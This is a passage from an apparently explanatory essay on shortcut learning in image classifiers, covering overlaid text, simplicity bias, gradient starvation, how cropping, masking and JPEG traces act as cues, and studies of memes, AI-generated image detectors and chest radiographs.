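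One measure of a feature's simplicity is the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that separates the classes as well as that feature allows. For a classifier that has to tell white swans from bears, a single cut-off on colour gets nearly everything right except polar bears, while a rule based on shape could be almost perfect but needs a much more complicated boundary. By this measure, text in a fixed place is about as simple as a feature can be, because a few pixels are bright when the text reads HAPPY and dark when it reads SAD, so one straight cut on their brightness separates the two classes.

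One of their experiments resembles overlaid text. They stacked a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph, with a 0 above every car and a 1 above every truck, and trained four well-known convolutional networks on 50,000 of these images. To find out which half of the image the networks used, they shuffled either the digits or the vehicles across the test images, so that the shuffled half no longer matched the label. Shuffling the digits reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling the vehicles left the predictions unchanged and barely moved the scores behind them. Yet GoogLeNet, one of the four networks, reached 95.4% accuracy when it trained on the vehicles alone.

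The digit filled half of each image, far more than a caption usually does. It was also a slightly better cue than the vehicle, since no network classified every vehicle correctly. A classifier that relied only on the best single cue would also use the digit. But a classifier that used both cues would have become less confident when they disagreed, and these networks did not.

Shah and colleagues built synthetic data with one simple feature that could predict at most 95% of labels and many complex features that could each predict all of them. Small fully connected networks reached about 95% accuracy on test data, but fell to 50% when the simple feature was shuffled. When trained without the simple feature, the same networks reached 100%, so they could learn the complex ones. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not fix the problem. This suggests that an image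 classifier could keep relying on an imperfect caption even when the picture is more reliable.

They also prove a result for networks with one hidden layer. Their data have one feature that needs a single cut to separate the classes, one that needs two, and many that are pure noise. After training, the weights on the simple feature are roughly √*d* times as large as those on the complex one, where *d* is the number of inputs. This holds even if the classes are much closer together on the simple feature, whereas in the logistic regression above, a feature with a smaller gap between the classes would always get the smaller weight.

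Simplicity is hard to define for photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier work relied on partly synthetic images because the field lacked a general and rigorous definition of a feature. They supply a definition for networks with one hidden layer. For a deep network and a real photograph, it is reasonable to describe the caption as simpler than the smile, but nobody can count the straight pieces a decision boundary would need to detect the smile.

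### Gradient starvation

The fading in the table is an example of gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases where features differ in frequency. If one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some, the common one lowers the loss first, and the rare one gets little gradient afterwards. Frequency alone would therefore put the copyright tag in PASCAL VOC at a disadvantage, since it is on only a fifth of the horse pictures. In the smile collection the words are on every photograph, so neither cue is more common.

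Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended the idea to features that differ in strength. They trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two curved groups of points on a plane. When the groups overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network learned a curved boundary that used both axes. When they moved the groups apart just enough for a straight line to separate them, the network used only the horizontal axis. Longer training, dropout, weight decay, a different optimiser and a different architecture all failed to restore the curved boundary.

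For the general result, they define features as the main independent directions in which the training examples vary, as measured through the network's gradients. Each direction has a strength *s*, and the trained network has a response *z*\* to it. If feature 1 is stronger than feature 2, and the training examples mix the two slightly, then

d*z*<sub>2</sub>\*/d(*s*<sub>1</sub>²) < 0.

In words, making the strong feature stronger reduces the trained network's response to the weak one. The proof covers two classes, two features and networks so wide that their output is nearly a linear function of their parameters. It also assumes the usual cross-entropy loss, whose two-class version is the logistic loss above.

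These mathematical features need not correspond to lettering or mouths. In the two-feature example, text and picture always rise and fall together, so by this definition they form a single feature and the theorem doesn't apply. The mechanism is the same, but the theorem doesn't prove that learning captions makes a classifier learn less about faces.

Their best-known experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. It uses Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green that the network must sort into low (0–4) and high (5–9). The colour matches the label 80 to 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test set. A normally trained network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% on the test, while a network trained on grey digits scored 73.0%. But a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape can predict at most 75% of them. Colour was therefore the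 better cue in training, and a classifier that selected cues only by how well they predict the labels would also have used it.

Another result supports starvation better. When Pezeshki and colleagues replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large output scores, test accuracy rose to 68.4% with the same training images, so the network had evidently already been able to learn the shapes. The improvement is probably overstated, because they chose the settings with access to the test set, as is customary for this benchmark.

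Pezeshki and colleagues also discuss a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move on every board. A network can learn chess or learn to follow the arrows, and it will typically learn the arrows because they are simpler. The loss is then close to zero, so nothing pushes the network to learn chess, although the book contains what it would need. They conclude that learning the arrows is harmless in itself, and the damage comes from not learning chess as well. By the same reasoning, a smile classifier could respond to the captions and still work if its evidence from faces was strong enough to outweigh a wrong caption.

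### How predictive a cue is, and how available

The strength of a cue combines two properties. A cue is predictive if it usually matches the label, and available if the network can easily extract it from the input. Fading a caption from white to light grey makes it less available but just as predictive. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied the two properties independently in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*.

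For each example, they generated two numbers, a core feature and a shortcut feature. Each number came from a bell curve centred above zero for one class and below zero for the other. A feature's predictivity, *ρ*, is the probability that its sign matches the label. They fixed *ρ* at 0.9 for the core feature and set it to 0.9 or lower for the shortcut. To build the input, they multiplied each number by its own amplification factor, *α*, and spread it along a random direction among 100 input values. Amplification makes a feature larger without making it more predictive. They also made features harder to extract through what they call nesting, which passes the features through layers of a random network.

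The researchers trained each network on 3,200 examples and then tested it on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features, including some in which the features disagreed. They used its answers to calculate how closely it followed the shortcut compared with the core feature. They then subtracted the same quantity for the statistically optimal classifier, because that classifier also makes some use of a predictive shortcut and only reliance beyond that counts as bias.

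When the two features were equally predictive, the networks preferred the more available one. With enough extra amplification, they preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive. In one of these comparisons, the shortcut had 64 times the amplification of the core feature but matched the label 85% of the time, compared with 90% for the core feature. Deeper networks had a larger bias toward the more available feature.

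Hermann and colleagues repeated the test with images containing a circle and a square, whose colours encoded the two features. They placed the shapes at random and enlarged the circle to make it more available. ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, relied too heavily on the larger shape, even when it was the poorer cue.

Size doesn't easily explain many text shortcuts, though. A copyright tag in the corner covers much less of the picture than a horse does, so if only area mattered, the classifier should learn the horse. It more likely learns the tag because the tag has strong contrast and looks the same every time, and the experiment with circles and squares didn't vary either property. A large watermark like the one on ImageNet's carton images also has the advantage of area.

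The last experiments used Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs with land or water backgrounds. The bird was the core feature and matched the label 99% of the time. As the experimenters made the background more predictive, ResNet-18 became more accurate when bird and background agreed and much less accurate when they conflicted. The optimal classifier changed far less. Covering parts of the background, removing its colour and enlarging the bird each improved accuracy on conflicting images. If captions behave like backgrounds, shrinking or fading them should also weaken the shortcut, even if they match the labels as well as before.

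#### Where the linear example stops applying

Hermann and colleagues found almost no bias in linear models, but a single hidden layer with a nonlinear activation, such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), was enough to produce a bias. This seems to contradict the logistic regression result above, where a linear classifier relied on the text nine times as heavily as on the picture.

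The difference comes from the data. In the two-feature example, text and picture always agree, so a classifier can rely on them in any proportion and still fit the labels, and gradient descent sets the proportion according to their scale. Hermann and colleagues used noisy features, each of which is sometimes right when the other is wrong, so their data favour one particular proportion. A linear classifier that trains for long enough will find it whatever the scale of the features, because it can give a small feature a large weight.

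The same would happen in the example if we added some conflict images to the training set. The picture would then be the only perfect cue, and the linear classifier's relative reliance on the text would shrink towards zero, though perhaps very slowly. We can't count on this in a nonlinear network. The networks that Shah and colleagues trained had perfect cues but still used a cue that was right only 95% of the time.

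The example is therefore a fair model of training when the data can't separate text from picture, but it is too optimistic when they can. It also assumes that the two features already exist, whereas a deep network has to build them from pixels. A detector for smiles may need several layers to develop together, and fitting the captions can remove most of the gradient before they do. Hermann and colleagues mention earlier experiments that fit this account. When two features were equally predictive, networks usually favoured the one that was easier to read from the untrained network.

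They offer a theory of the nonlinear case as well. For a very wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, they derive that the network is more sensitive to feature 1 when

*a*<sub>1</sub>*μ*<sub>1</sub> > *a*<sub>2</sub>*μ*<sub>2</sub>,

where *a* is availability and *μ* increases with predictivity. If the features are equally predictive, the more available one always wins. Taken literally, the formula says that a cue that is right 85% of the time will beat one that is right 90% of the time if it is about 1.24 times as available.

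I wouldn't take it quite so literally.

The derivation assumes very little noise and approximates the network's mathematical form. It also measures the two features' sensitivities through successive derivatives, which are identical up to the eighth and differ only at the ninth. The result shows the direction of the bias but little about its size.

### Planted patches in different kinds of network

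The type of network and how it trains might also affect how readily it learns to rely on a shortcut. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) compared three types of network on four collections of small images: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). They put a white square of 4 × 4 pixels, about 2% of the area of an MNIST image, on every training image, in a different place for each class. They then measured each network's reliance on the square as the difference between its accuracy on images with the squares and on images without them.

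On all four collections, accuracy was nearly perfect with the squares and much lower without them. The gap was largest for vision transformers, smaller for fully connected networks, and smallest for convolutional networks. Suhail and Sethi give the sizes of the gaps only in charts, so the ranking is the main result. The gap also grew during training and was larger at high learning rates than at low ones.

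A later version, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), appeared as a student abstract at the AAAI conference. It adds a second kind of cue, a change in the brightness of one region, but it compares network types only on the position cue. It also tests transformers without positional encodings, the numbers that mark where each patch of the image came from. The paper contradicts itself about these transformers. Its summary describes them as especially prone to ignoring the real image, while its results section describes them as close to convolutional networks and reports the largest gap in transformers with the encodings.

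The results section is more plausible. The white square looks the same in every class, and only its location reveals the label. Without positional encodings, a transformer treats its patches as an unordered set, so it should have trouble using that location.

The ranking may have other causes. Small transformers often learn poorly from small datasets, so a transformer could do badly on the unmarked images because it could not have learned the task well even without the squares. Training each network on unmarked images as well would have separated the two explanations. The learning-rate result has a similar problem, since a network with a low learning rate has also made less progress after the same number of steps. The two-feature example does not resolve this, because its 9:1 ratio is the same at every learning rate.

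By contrast, *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* compares transformers with convolutional networks on three benchmarks and finds the transformers more robust when pre-trained on a large enough dataset. The paper attributes this to their ability to generalise from examples where the spurious correlation fails. Suhail and Sethi's training sets contain no such examples, since the square always matches the class.

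The white square resembles overlaid text in its high contrast, sharp edges and perfect repetition. The main difference is that it has no distinctive shape, so only its position can indicate the class. This makes the shortcut harder for convolutional networks to use, as in Geirhos and colleagues' example of the stars and moons. Convolutional filters can, however, easily detect lettering that differs between classes. On the carton watermark, Li and colleagues found a larger drop in accuracy for the convolutional ResNet-50 than for the transformers they tested, so the white-square results are not a good reason to choose a convolutional network as protection against captions. A white square also cannot test whether a pretrained model reads words.

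Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *Measuring the Layer-Wise Impact of Image Shortcuts on Deep Model Features*, studied planted patch-like cues in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They identify forgetting, in which the networks lose features that don't depend on the patch, as a key reason for the loss of accuracy. In gradient starvation, by contrast, the network fails to develop those features, and in the two-feature example the picture's weight never shrinks. Forgetting would fit Suhail and Sethi's observation that accuracy on unmarked images kept getting worse relative to accuracy on marked ones during long training. If forgetting also happens with text, stopping early might save some of what a network has learned about the picture, but a developer watching only a matched validation set would have no reason to stop.

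## How cropping and other image preparation change what is learned

Before a network receives a photograph, software usually resizes it to a fixed input size, often 224 × 224 pixels, and may also crop it, mirror it or cover part of it. In training, some of these steps are randomized, so the network receives a different version of the photograph on each pass. Developers add the random steps mainly to reduce overfitting, but they also determine how much of any overlaid text reaches the network, and how often.

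### What the standard steps do to text

Resizing keeps text but usually shrinks it. Letters 20 pixels tall in a photograph 1,000 pixels tall end up between 4 and 5 pixels tall at the usual input size. A pretrained model probably can't read them, but they still leave a pale smudge in a fixed place. That may be enough for a classifier that relies on the text's presence, position or appearance.

A centre crop removes the edges of an image. The usual preparation for testing on ImageNet scales the shorter side to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 × 224. For a photograph in 4:3 format, this cuts off about 17% of the width on each side and 6% of the height at the top and bottom. A small tag in a corner disappears, as the web addresses on ImageNet's carton pictures usually do. A caption band across the top 15% of the photograph loses about two-fifths of its height, which may make the words unreadable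 without hiding that there is a caption. A watermark across the middle remains and fills a larger share of the cropped image.

During training, a random resized crop picks a rectangle of random size, shape and position from the picture and stretches it to the input size. In PyTorch, a popular software library, the rectangle covers 8% to 100% of the picture by default.

A horizontal flip mirrors the picture, usually in a random half of cases. The network can learn reversed letters as a second pattern, so flipping does little to stop it from using a caption. Flipping can, however, remove a cue that depends only on left and right. If smiling faces have a white square at the bottom left and unsmiling faces have one at the bottom right, random flipping puts the square on each side equally often in both classes. If the square is replaced with a word, the cue remains, because reversed letters mark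 the pictures in which the word has changed sides.

Masking covers the text with a patch of flat colour. If only one class has patches, they identify that class as reliably as the text did.

| Step | Caption band along the top | Small tag in a corner | Watermark across the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resize | stays, smaller | stays, perhaps as a smudge | stays, smaller |
| Centre crop | loses its outer part | usually disappears | stays, and fills more of the image |
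| Random resized crop | in some crops, usually incomplete | in few crops | in most crops |
| Horizontal flip | stays at the top, reversed | changes sides, reversed | stays, reversed |
| Mask over the text | leaves a flat strip | leaves a flat patch | also hides part of the object |

Some of these steps make little sense for certain kinds of image. Swaraj, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Are Data Augmentation and Segmentation Always Necessary?*, object to flipping chest radiographs because a classifier would never receive a mirrored one in practice. Flipping also moves the heart and any L or R marker to the wrong side.

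### How often a random crop contains the caption

Suppose every photograph in the smile collection has its word in a band across the top 15%, and each training crop keeps the full width and half the height. The top edge of the crop can fall anywhere from the top of the photograph to halfway down, with equal probability. The crop touches the band only if its top edge falls in the first 15% of the height, so the probability is

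0.15 / 0.50 = 0.30.

In the other 70% of crops, the network has to classify the face from the picture. A crop covering a fraction *h* of the image's height touches a band covering a fraction *b* with probability *b*/(1 − *h*), capped at 1. Crops of 80% of the height touch the band three-quarters of the time, and crops of 85% or more always do.

A half-height crop that touches the band almost never contains all of it, and only 15% of half-height crops contain at least half the band's height. If the same band ran across the middle of the photograph, every half-height crop would touch it and 70% would contain all of it. A corner tag that takes up 15% of the height and 15% of the width would appear in only 9% of crops that halved both dimensions.

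The crops without text keep the training loss from falling to near zero as soon as the network has learned the captions. In the earlier two-feature example, the text contributed 4.5 to the score and the picture 0.5 after a training time of 15.2. If the text is missing from a random 70% of training images, each contributes about 2.3 after the same training time. The classifier's confidence in the correct label on a text-free image rises from 62% to 91%. On a conflict image, the classifier is now close to undecided, and further training moves it towards the picture's label.

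Real crops are less helpful than this because they can also remove the intended cue. If the mouth is 60% of the way down the photograph, a half-height crop misses it whenever the crop's top edge is in the top 10% of the photograph. That happens in 20% of crops, all of which contain part of the caption. Another 10% contain both the caption and the mouth, and 70% contain only the mouth. In the 20% without the mouth, the text is the best cue available, so training on those crops encourages the network to learn it.

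Cropping also never turns an agreeing image into a conflict image, so the mix rate stays at zero and training never penalises the classifier for relying on visible text. A classifier trained this way may do well on photographs without captions but still predict the class named in a wrong caption.

### When training and validation images have different crops

Developers often train on random crops and validate on whole images or centre crops, which changes how much text is in the network's input. Suppose a smile classifier is always right when any of the caption is visible and right 80% of the time when none is. If 30% of the half-height training crops show some of the caption, it scores 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 80% = 86% on them. It scores 100% on whole validation photographs, which all show their captions, and 80% on photographs with no text. Random crops make the training images harder, so validation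 accuracy is often higher than training accuracy, and developers probably wouldn't take the 100% as a sign of a problem.

Cropping can also expose the shortcut by accident. If the classifier trains on whole photographs but the validation crop removes the caption, the validation set no longer matches the training set and accuracy falls. This drop is useful evidence of the shortcut, but a developer could easily mistake it for overfitting.

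If both crops always remove the caption, the classifier can't learn it, and the validation score is a fair estimate of how well it recognises smiles in similar photographs. That estimate depends on using the same crop after release. If software later feeds in whole photographs, they will contain lettering that was absent from the training images, and nobody has measured how the classifier responds to it.

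Cropping also changes the size of the text. When both are resized to the same input height, letters in a half-height crop are twice as tall as in the whole photograph. A network that has learned the captions at one size may respond less to them at another, so a low validation score doesn't necessarily mean that the network has learned more about faces.

### Making the ordinary images from the memes

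Cropping can also supply training images that differ from the captioned ones in little except the caption. In *MEMETECTOR*, Koutlis, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2022) used this method to train a classifier to separate memes from ordinary images. They use "meme" to mean a picture with text laid over it for effect, usually at the top or bottom, so text is partly the intended cue. The classifier still has to avoid calling every picture with writing a meme, since ordinary photographs contain shop signs, book covers and subtitles.

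Researchers started with 10,000 memes from a public dataset. A text detector marked the words, and a program then tried 17,000 rectangles of different sizes, shapes and positions on each meme and kept the largest one that contained no words. It failed on 16 memes, which left 9,984 pairs of a meme and its text-free crop. On average, the crop covered 64.3% of the meme's area. The two images in each pair share a background, so a classifier can't rely much on the people and objects in them to identify the meme.

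Koutlis and colleagues also took ordinary images from a large web-scraped collection, 9,984 with text and 9,984 without. They then built 13 versions of the "ordinary" class. One consisted entirely of crops. The other 12 combined three proportions of web images (33%, 67% and 100%) with four proportions of text among those web images (0%, 33%, 67% and 100%). They trained a small vision transformer from scratch on each version and tested each model on all 13, giving 169 training-test pairs. Half of each test set was memes. They kept each meme and its crop in the same part of the split.

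Accuracy ranged from 89.0% to 97.8%. It was lowest for a classifier trained only on crops and tested on web images that all contained text. The same classifier scored 94.1% when the ordinary test images were crops and 93.1% when they were web images without text.

The test memes were the same each time, so the drop from 94.1% to 89.0% comes entirely from the ordinary images, where accuracy must have fallen by about 10 percentage points. This makes sense, because the classifier's training data included no examples of ordinary images with text. But the drop is small compared with that of a classifier that labeled every image with text a meme, which would get all the memes right and all the ordinary images wrong, for an accuracy of about 50%.

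The transformer therefore learned something more specific than the presence of text, even when only memes had any. Koutlis and colleagues suggest that it used the look of the letters. In their attention maps, its attention was concentrated on a few seemingly random parts of each caption, which would be enough to recognise a typeface. Some of the text in the web images may also have been too small to matter, since one detected piece of text was enough to put an image in that group.

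Training on one-third crops and two-thirds web images with text gave the best results on most test sets. On web images with text, the network trained on this mixture scored 95.5%, compared with 94.7% for its best result without crops. The difference is roughly 15 images in a test set of about 2,000. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet scored 95.3% on the same test set without training on any crops. The crops appear to help a little, but including ordinary images with text matters more, since the classifier scored 89.0% without them.

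The scores don't transfer well to images from Twitter. Koutlis and colleagues collected 3,192 images from Twitter searches for "meme" and similar terms, labelled them by hand and measured an accuracy of 73%. Labelling every image as ordinary would have been 58% to 60% accurate. Their count of detected memes is inconsistent with their counts of false positives and false negatives, so precision and recall are uncertain, but accuracy is the same whichever count is wrong. Many of the Twitter memes had formats absent from the training set.

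### Cropping only one class

Pairing memes with their own crops is risky because only the ordinary images have been cropped. For example, if a square meme has captions across the top 18% and bottom 18%, the text-free rectangle between them is 64% as tall as it is wide. Resizing that rectangle to 250 × 250 pixels, as Koutlis and colleagues did with all their images, makes everything in it about 1.56 times taller relative to its width. A network could learn to classify images with stretched faces as ordinary without using the captions at all.

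Their results suggest that the network did not mainly learn to recognise ordinary images by signs of cropping. If it had, it should have done badly on web images that had not been through the cropping program, but the classifier trained only on crops lost just one point on web images without text.

Cropping the images of only one class can leave other traces. A small crop enlarged to the input size is blurrier than an uncropped original. JPEG compression can also reveal a crop. JPEG, the usual format for photographs, divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and discards fine detail within each block, leaving faint edges between them. Cropping usually shifts this grid relative to the new edge of the picture, and saving the crop as a JPEG adds a second grid over the first. If someone trims the captions off the smiling faces and leaves the unsmiling ones uncropped, any of these traces could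 match the label as perfectly as the captions did.

#### Evidence from detectors of generated images

The clearest evidence that networks use such traces comes from programs built to tell photographs from AI-generated images. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) compared datasets for this task and found that nearly all the photographs had been through JPEG compression, while the generated images were PNG files, which lose no detail. The photographs also came in many sizes, but each generator produced images of one fixed size.

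Grommelt and colleagues trained ResNet-50 detectors on one of these datasets, GenImage. When they compressed the generated test images, even lightly, the detectors began to classify them as photographs. Compression might have caused this by erasing traces of the generator, so they also compressed a set of previously uncompressed photographs of faces, which contain no such traces. One detector classified 80.5% of these as photographs before compression, 94.8% after very light compression and 100% after heavy compression, so compression itself was evidently a cue for "photograph".

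They found a similar effect for size, with detectors doing worse on photographs close in size to the generated images in their training set. Resizing the inputs doesn't hide the original size, because it leaves different traces in large and small pictures. Cropping every image to the same dimensions doesn't solve the problem either, because a fixed crop from a large photograph shows a smaller part of the scene, and the objects in it look bigger.

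To fix this, they matched the two classes. They kept only photographs saved at one JPEG quality setting, compressed the generated images to the same setting, chose photographs of about the same size as the generated ones, and cropped and resized both classes identically. This reduced the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000, but average accuracy across different generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for ResNet-50 and from 74.1% to 85.8% for a transformer. They also compressed the PNG test images for the new detectors, so the test images also differ slightly between the old and new results.

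Applying random JPEG compression to all the training images is an easier remedy, but Grommelt and colleagues argue that it leaves part of the cue in place, because the photographs are then compressed twice and the generated images only once. The same reasoning applies to captions. If the two classes were cropped differently beforehand, randomly cropping both makes that difference harder to see but doesn't remove it.

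Later work treats the compression difference as an established problem. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) warns that this difference can significantly alter the results of a detector trained and tested on the affected datasets. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) tests on a version of GenImage with recompressed generated images and on another dataset that stores both classes in raw format. It also uses test sets of images generated from automatic descriptions of real photographs, to keep the content of the two classes similar.

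#### Cropping by hand

Cropping skin-lesion photographs by hand to remove one cue might introduce another. *Quantifying acceptable artefact ranges for dermatologic classification algorithms* uses a public archive in which several thousand pictures of moles have coloured marking disks beside the mole, and reports that networks used the disks as cues in early experiments. Resizing the rectangular photographs to squares also distorted them. The researchers therefore cropped the pictures by hand to a roughly square region, with a margin no wider than the lesion, and left out the disks where possible.

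Cropping every picture by one rule is much safer than cropping only the marked ones, but a disk close to a mole still forces a tighter crop than an empty background does. If most of the disks are in pictures of harmless moles, harmless moles could look slightly larger in the finished images. This is a guess about this dataset, but anyone who crops around text could check for this effect by comparing crop sizes and shapes between classes.

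### Chest radiographs with the lungs removed, or nothing but the lungs

Markers on a radiograph usually lie outside the lungs, so a crop or mask can separate them from most of the medical evidence. Researchers have removed the lungs from images to test whether a classifier still works, which would mean it is using something else. They have also kept only the lungs, so that the classifier can't use the markers.

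In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) hid the lungs in radiographs from four public datasets. They scaled each image so that its shorter side was 360 pixels, then covered the centre with a black square 300 pixels wide, leaving a 30-pixel border at each end of the shorter dimension. They then trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to identify which dataset an image came from. The AUC was at least 0.92 for every pair of datasets and 0.999 for some pairs.

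Most early COVID studies took their positive and negative images from different datasets, so their networks could have used this cue. The experiment doesn't show that any published COVID detector used it, or that the cue was text. The border also contains shoulders, background and the edges of the exposed area. Maguolo and Nanni also noticed that one dataset had unusually strong contrast.

With a smaller square of 240 pixels, they tried to remove some of these other cues by evening out the contrast and trimming the top and bottom of each image, in case the network was using the image's proportions. The lowest AUC barely changed, at 0.921, but the network assigned 59 of the 144 COVID images to the right dataset, down from 88 with the largest square.

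Maguolo and Nanni next trained the network to separate COVID images from the rest and tested it on negative images from a dataset not used in training. The AUC fell to between 0.36 and 0.68. The lowest value, well below chance, came from a dataset of children's radiographs. They explain that these looked very different from the negative images in training, so the network classified them as COVID.

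#### Keeping only the lungs

Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19*, instead trained a network to trace the lungs, blacked out everything else, cropped each image to the lungs and resized it. They then trained three kinds of convolutional network to distinguish COVID, other pneumonia and normal lungs, using either the full images or the lungs alone.

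Teixeira and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which is high only if the classifier finds most of the cases of a disease and most of its positive answers are correct. The best F1 for COVID fell from 0.94 on full images to 0.83 on lungs alone. For other pneumonia it fell only from 0.91 to 0.89, and for normal lungs it stayed at 0.92. Heatmaps for the full-image classifiers highlighted writing on some of the radiographs. The researchers suspect the cue was the "AP Portable" mark from bedside machines.

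The score could have fallen because the classifier lost a shortcut, or because the mask removed useful medical information, such as the part of the lung that overlaps the heart. A matched test set can't distinguish between these two explanations.

Their check on the source of the images is more informative. Networks trained to recognise the dataset instead of the disease reached an average F1 of 0.93 on full images and 0.78 on lungs alone, so removing everything outside the lungs made the source harder to recognise but did not hide it. Some of the remaining signal may have come from the disease itself, because one dataset supplied 418 of the 503 COVID images and another supplied nearly all the normal ones. A network that could diagnose COVID could therefore also make a good guess at the source.

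When Teixeira and colleagues trained networks on images from some COVID sources and tested them on others, the best network had a respectable average F1 of 0.74. They ran this test only with images showing just the lungs, so we can't tell whether full images would have given a lower score. Images from one large COVID-negative dataset also appeared in both the training and test sets.

Arias-Londoño, Gómez-García and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence applied to chest X-Ray images*, compared raw, cropped and masked images, using more than 79,500 radiographs. On the raw images, heatmaps sometimes highlighted areas away from the lungs. Cropping to a square around the lungs moved the highlighted areas inwards but left some errors, presumably because the square also includes tissue beside and between the lungs. Blacking out everything except the lungs corrected most of these errors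 but gave the lowest accuracy of the three, 91.5%. They accepted the lower accuracy in exchange for a classifier whose decisions they could explain.

Heatmaps are still the main argument for masking in some recent work. Swaraj and colleagues use them to recommend isolating the lungs, and point to wires and pacemakers as possible cues outside the lungs. They report a precision of 95.21% for their method, but they trained and tested it on a random split of one collection, so this figure isn't evidence that masking helps at a new hospital.

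#### What the mask itself reveals

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) combined the two approaches in *Mask of truth*. They prepared five versions of each of 93,203 radiographs from PadChest, a Spanish dataset: the full image, the lungs alone, everything except the lungs, and the last two again with a rectangle around the lungs instead of their exact outline. They trained networks on each version to detect five conditions, then tested every network on all five versions.

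The mask is a rectangle because an exact mask would reveal the shape of the lungs. An enlarged heart or fluid around a lung changes the lung's outline, so a lung-shaped mask can still contain medical information. A black rectangle reveals only the lungs' overall extent, and it also hides the heart.

Even with the rectangle blacked out in both training and testing, the AUC was at least 0.74 for every condition. For pneumonia, a simple classifier given only the patient's sex, year of birth and the direction of the X-ray beam had an AUC of 0.60, so the edges of the image held more information about pneumonia than those three facts.

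For all five conditions, the networks trained on full images did better on images without lungs than on images with only lungs. On exact cut-outs of the lungs, they were near or below chance for three of the conditions. They did much better when the rectangle around the lungs was visible, which suggests that they relied on things close to the lungs as well as on the image border. They may have done worse on lung-only images partly because a pair of lungs on a black background looks less like a normal radiograph than a radiograph with a hole in it does.

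To find out whether the images without lungs contained legitimate evidence, Sourget and colleagues showed them to a radiology resident, who found 2 of 35 cases. One was an enlarged heart that the mask had left visible. The resident also found many of the full images difficult without knowing the direction of the beam, so the result doesn't cleanly measure what the masks removed. Still, it makes it unlikely that the networks were using ordinary medical signs that the masks had missed.

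The same study directly demonstrates the effect of one-sided masking. In photographs of the eye, doctors look for glaucoma in the optic disc, the spot where the nerve leaves the eye. A network trained on the disc alone had an AUC of 0.78. When Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the visible region in only the images with glaucoma, the AUC rose to 1.0. The eyes had not changed, so the network was responding to the size of the opening in the mask.

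Text at the edge was not a strong cue in those eye photographs. One of the three cameras printed text there, and heatmaps highlighted the edges, but networks given only the area outside the disc had AUCs of 0.58 and 0.44, close to chance.

Masking did not reliably help the chest classifiers at another institution either. On radiographs from the NIH, the networks trained without lungs were mostly close to chance, as we would expect if they had learned cues specific to the Spanish dataset, but the networks trained on lungs alone did little better. Training on full images gave the best AUC for three of the five conditions, including 0.72 for an enlarged heart, compared with 0.58 for training with exact lung masks. However, Sourget and colleagues tested every network on full NIH images. The lung-only networks had not been trained on images showing ribs, shoulders and markers, so the comparison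 underestimates how well they could do if the new hospital masked its images in the same way.

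## Why validation accuracy stays high while test accuracy falls

The same classifier can get very different scores on two sets of images just because the sets contain different shares of conflict images. Suppose every image in a set of *N* has text that points to one of the labels. Then (1 − *m*)*N* of them are agreeing images and *mN* are conflict images. If the classifier gets a fraction *A*<sub>agree</sub> of the first kind right and *A*<sub>conflict</sub> of the second, we can add up its correct answers and divide by *N*:

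accuracy = (1 − *m*) × *A*<sub>agree</sub> + *m* × *A*<sub>conflict</sub>.

A pure text reader is a classifier that always predicts the label indicated by the text in the image, whether it uses the meaning of the words or only the appearance of the lettering. It gets every agreeing image right and every conflict image wrong, so its accuracy is 1 − *m*, where *m* is the fraction of conflict images. Its accuracy is therefore 99% on a validation set with *m* = 0.01, 50% on a test set with *m* = 0.5, and 0% on a test set with *m* = 1.

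Most classifiers also use the picture to some extent. A classifier that correctly labels 99% of agreeing images and 30% of conflict images has an accuracy of 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 30% = 64.5% at *m* = 0.5. The table compares it with one that uses only the text and one that ignores the text and is right 95% of the time.

| Mix rate *m* | Pure text reader | Uses text and picture | Ignores text |
|---|---|---|---|
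| 0 | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 98.3% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 92.1% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 64.5% | 95% |
| 1 | 0% | 30% | 95% |

When *m* is small, the overall score is nearly useless for estimating *A*<sub>conflict</sub>. At *m* = 0.01, a classifier would score 98.3% overall if it got 99.3% of agreeing images and no conflict images right, or if it got 98.3% of agreeing images and all conflict images right.

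If the two accuracies are the same in both sets, the drop from validation to test is

(*m*<sub>test</sub> − *m*<sub>val</sub>) × (*A*<sub>agree</sub> − *A*<sub>conflict</sub>).

For the classifier that uses both cues, raising the mix rate *m* from 0.01 to 0.5 lowers accuracy by 0.49 × 69 = 33.8 points. If the test set has the same mix rate as the validation set, accuracy does not drop, even for a classifier that uses only the text.

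Images without text need a term of their own. If the shares of agreeing, conflict and text-free images are *p*, *q* and *r*, which add up to 1, then

accuracy = *p* × *A*<sub>agree</sub> + *q* × *A*<sub>conflict</sub> + *r* × *A*<sub>none</sub>.

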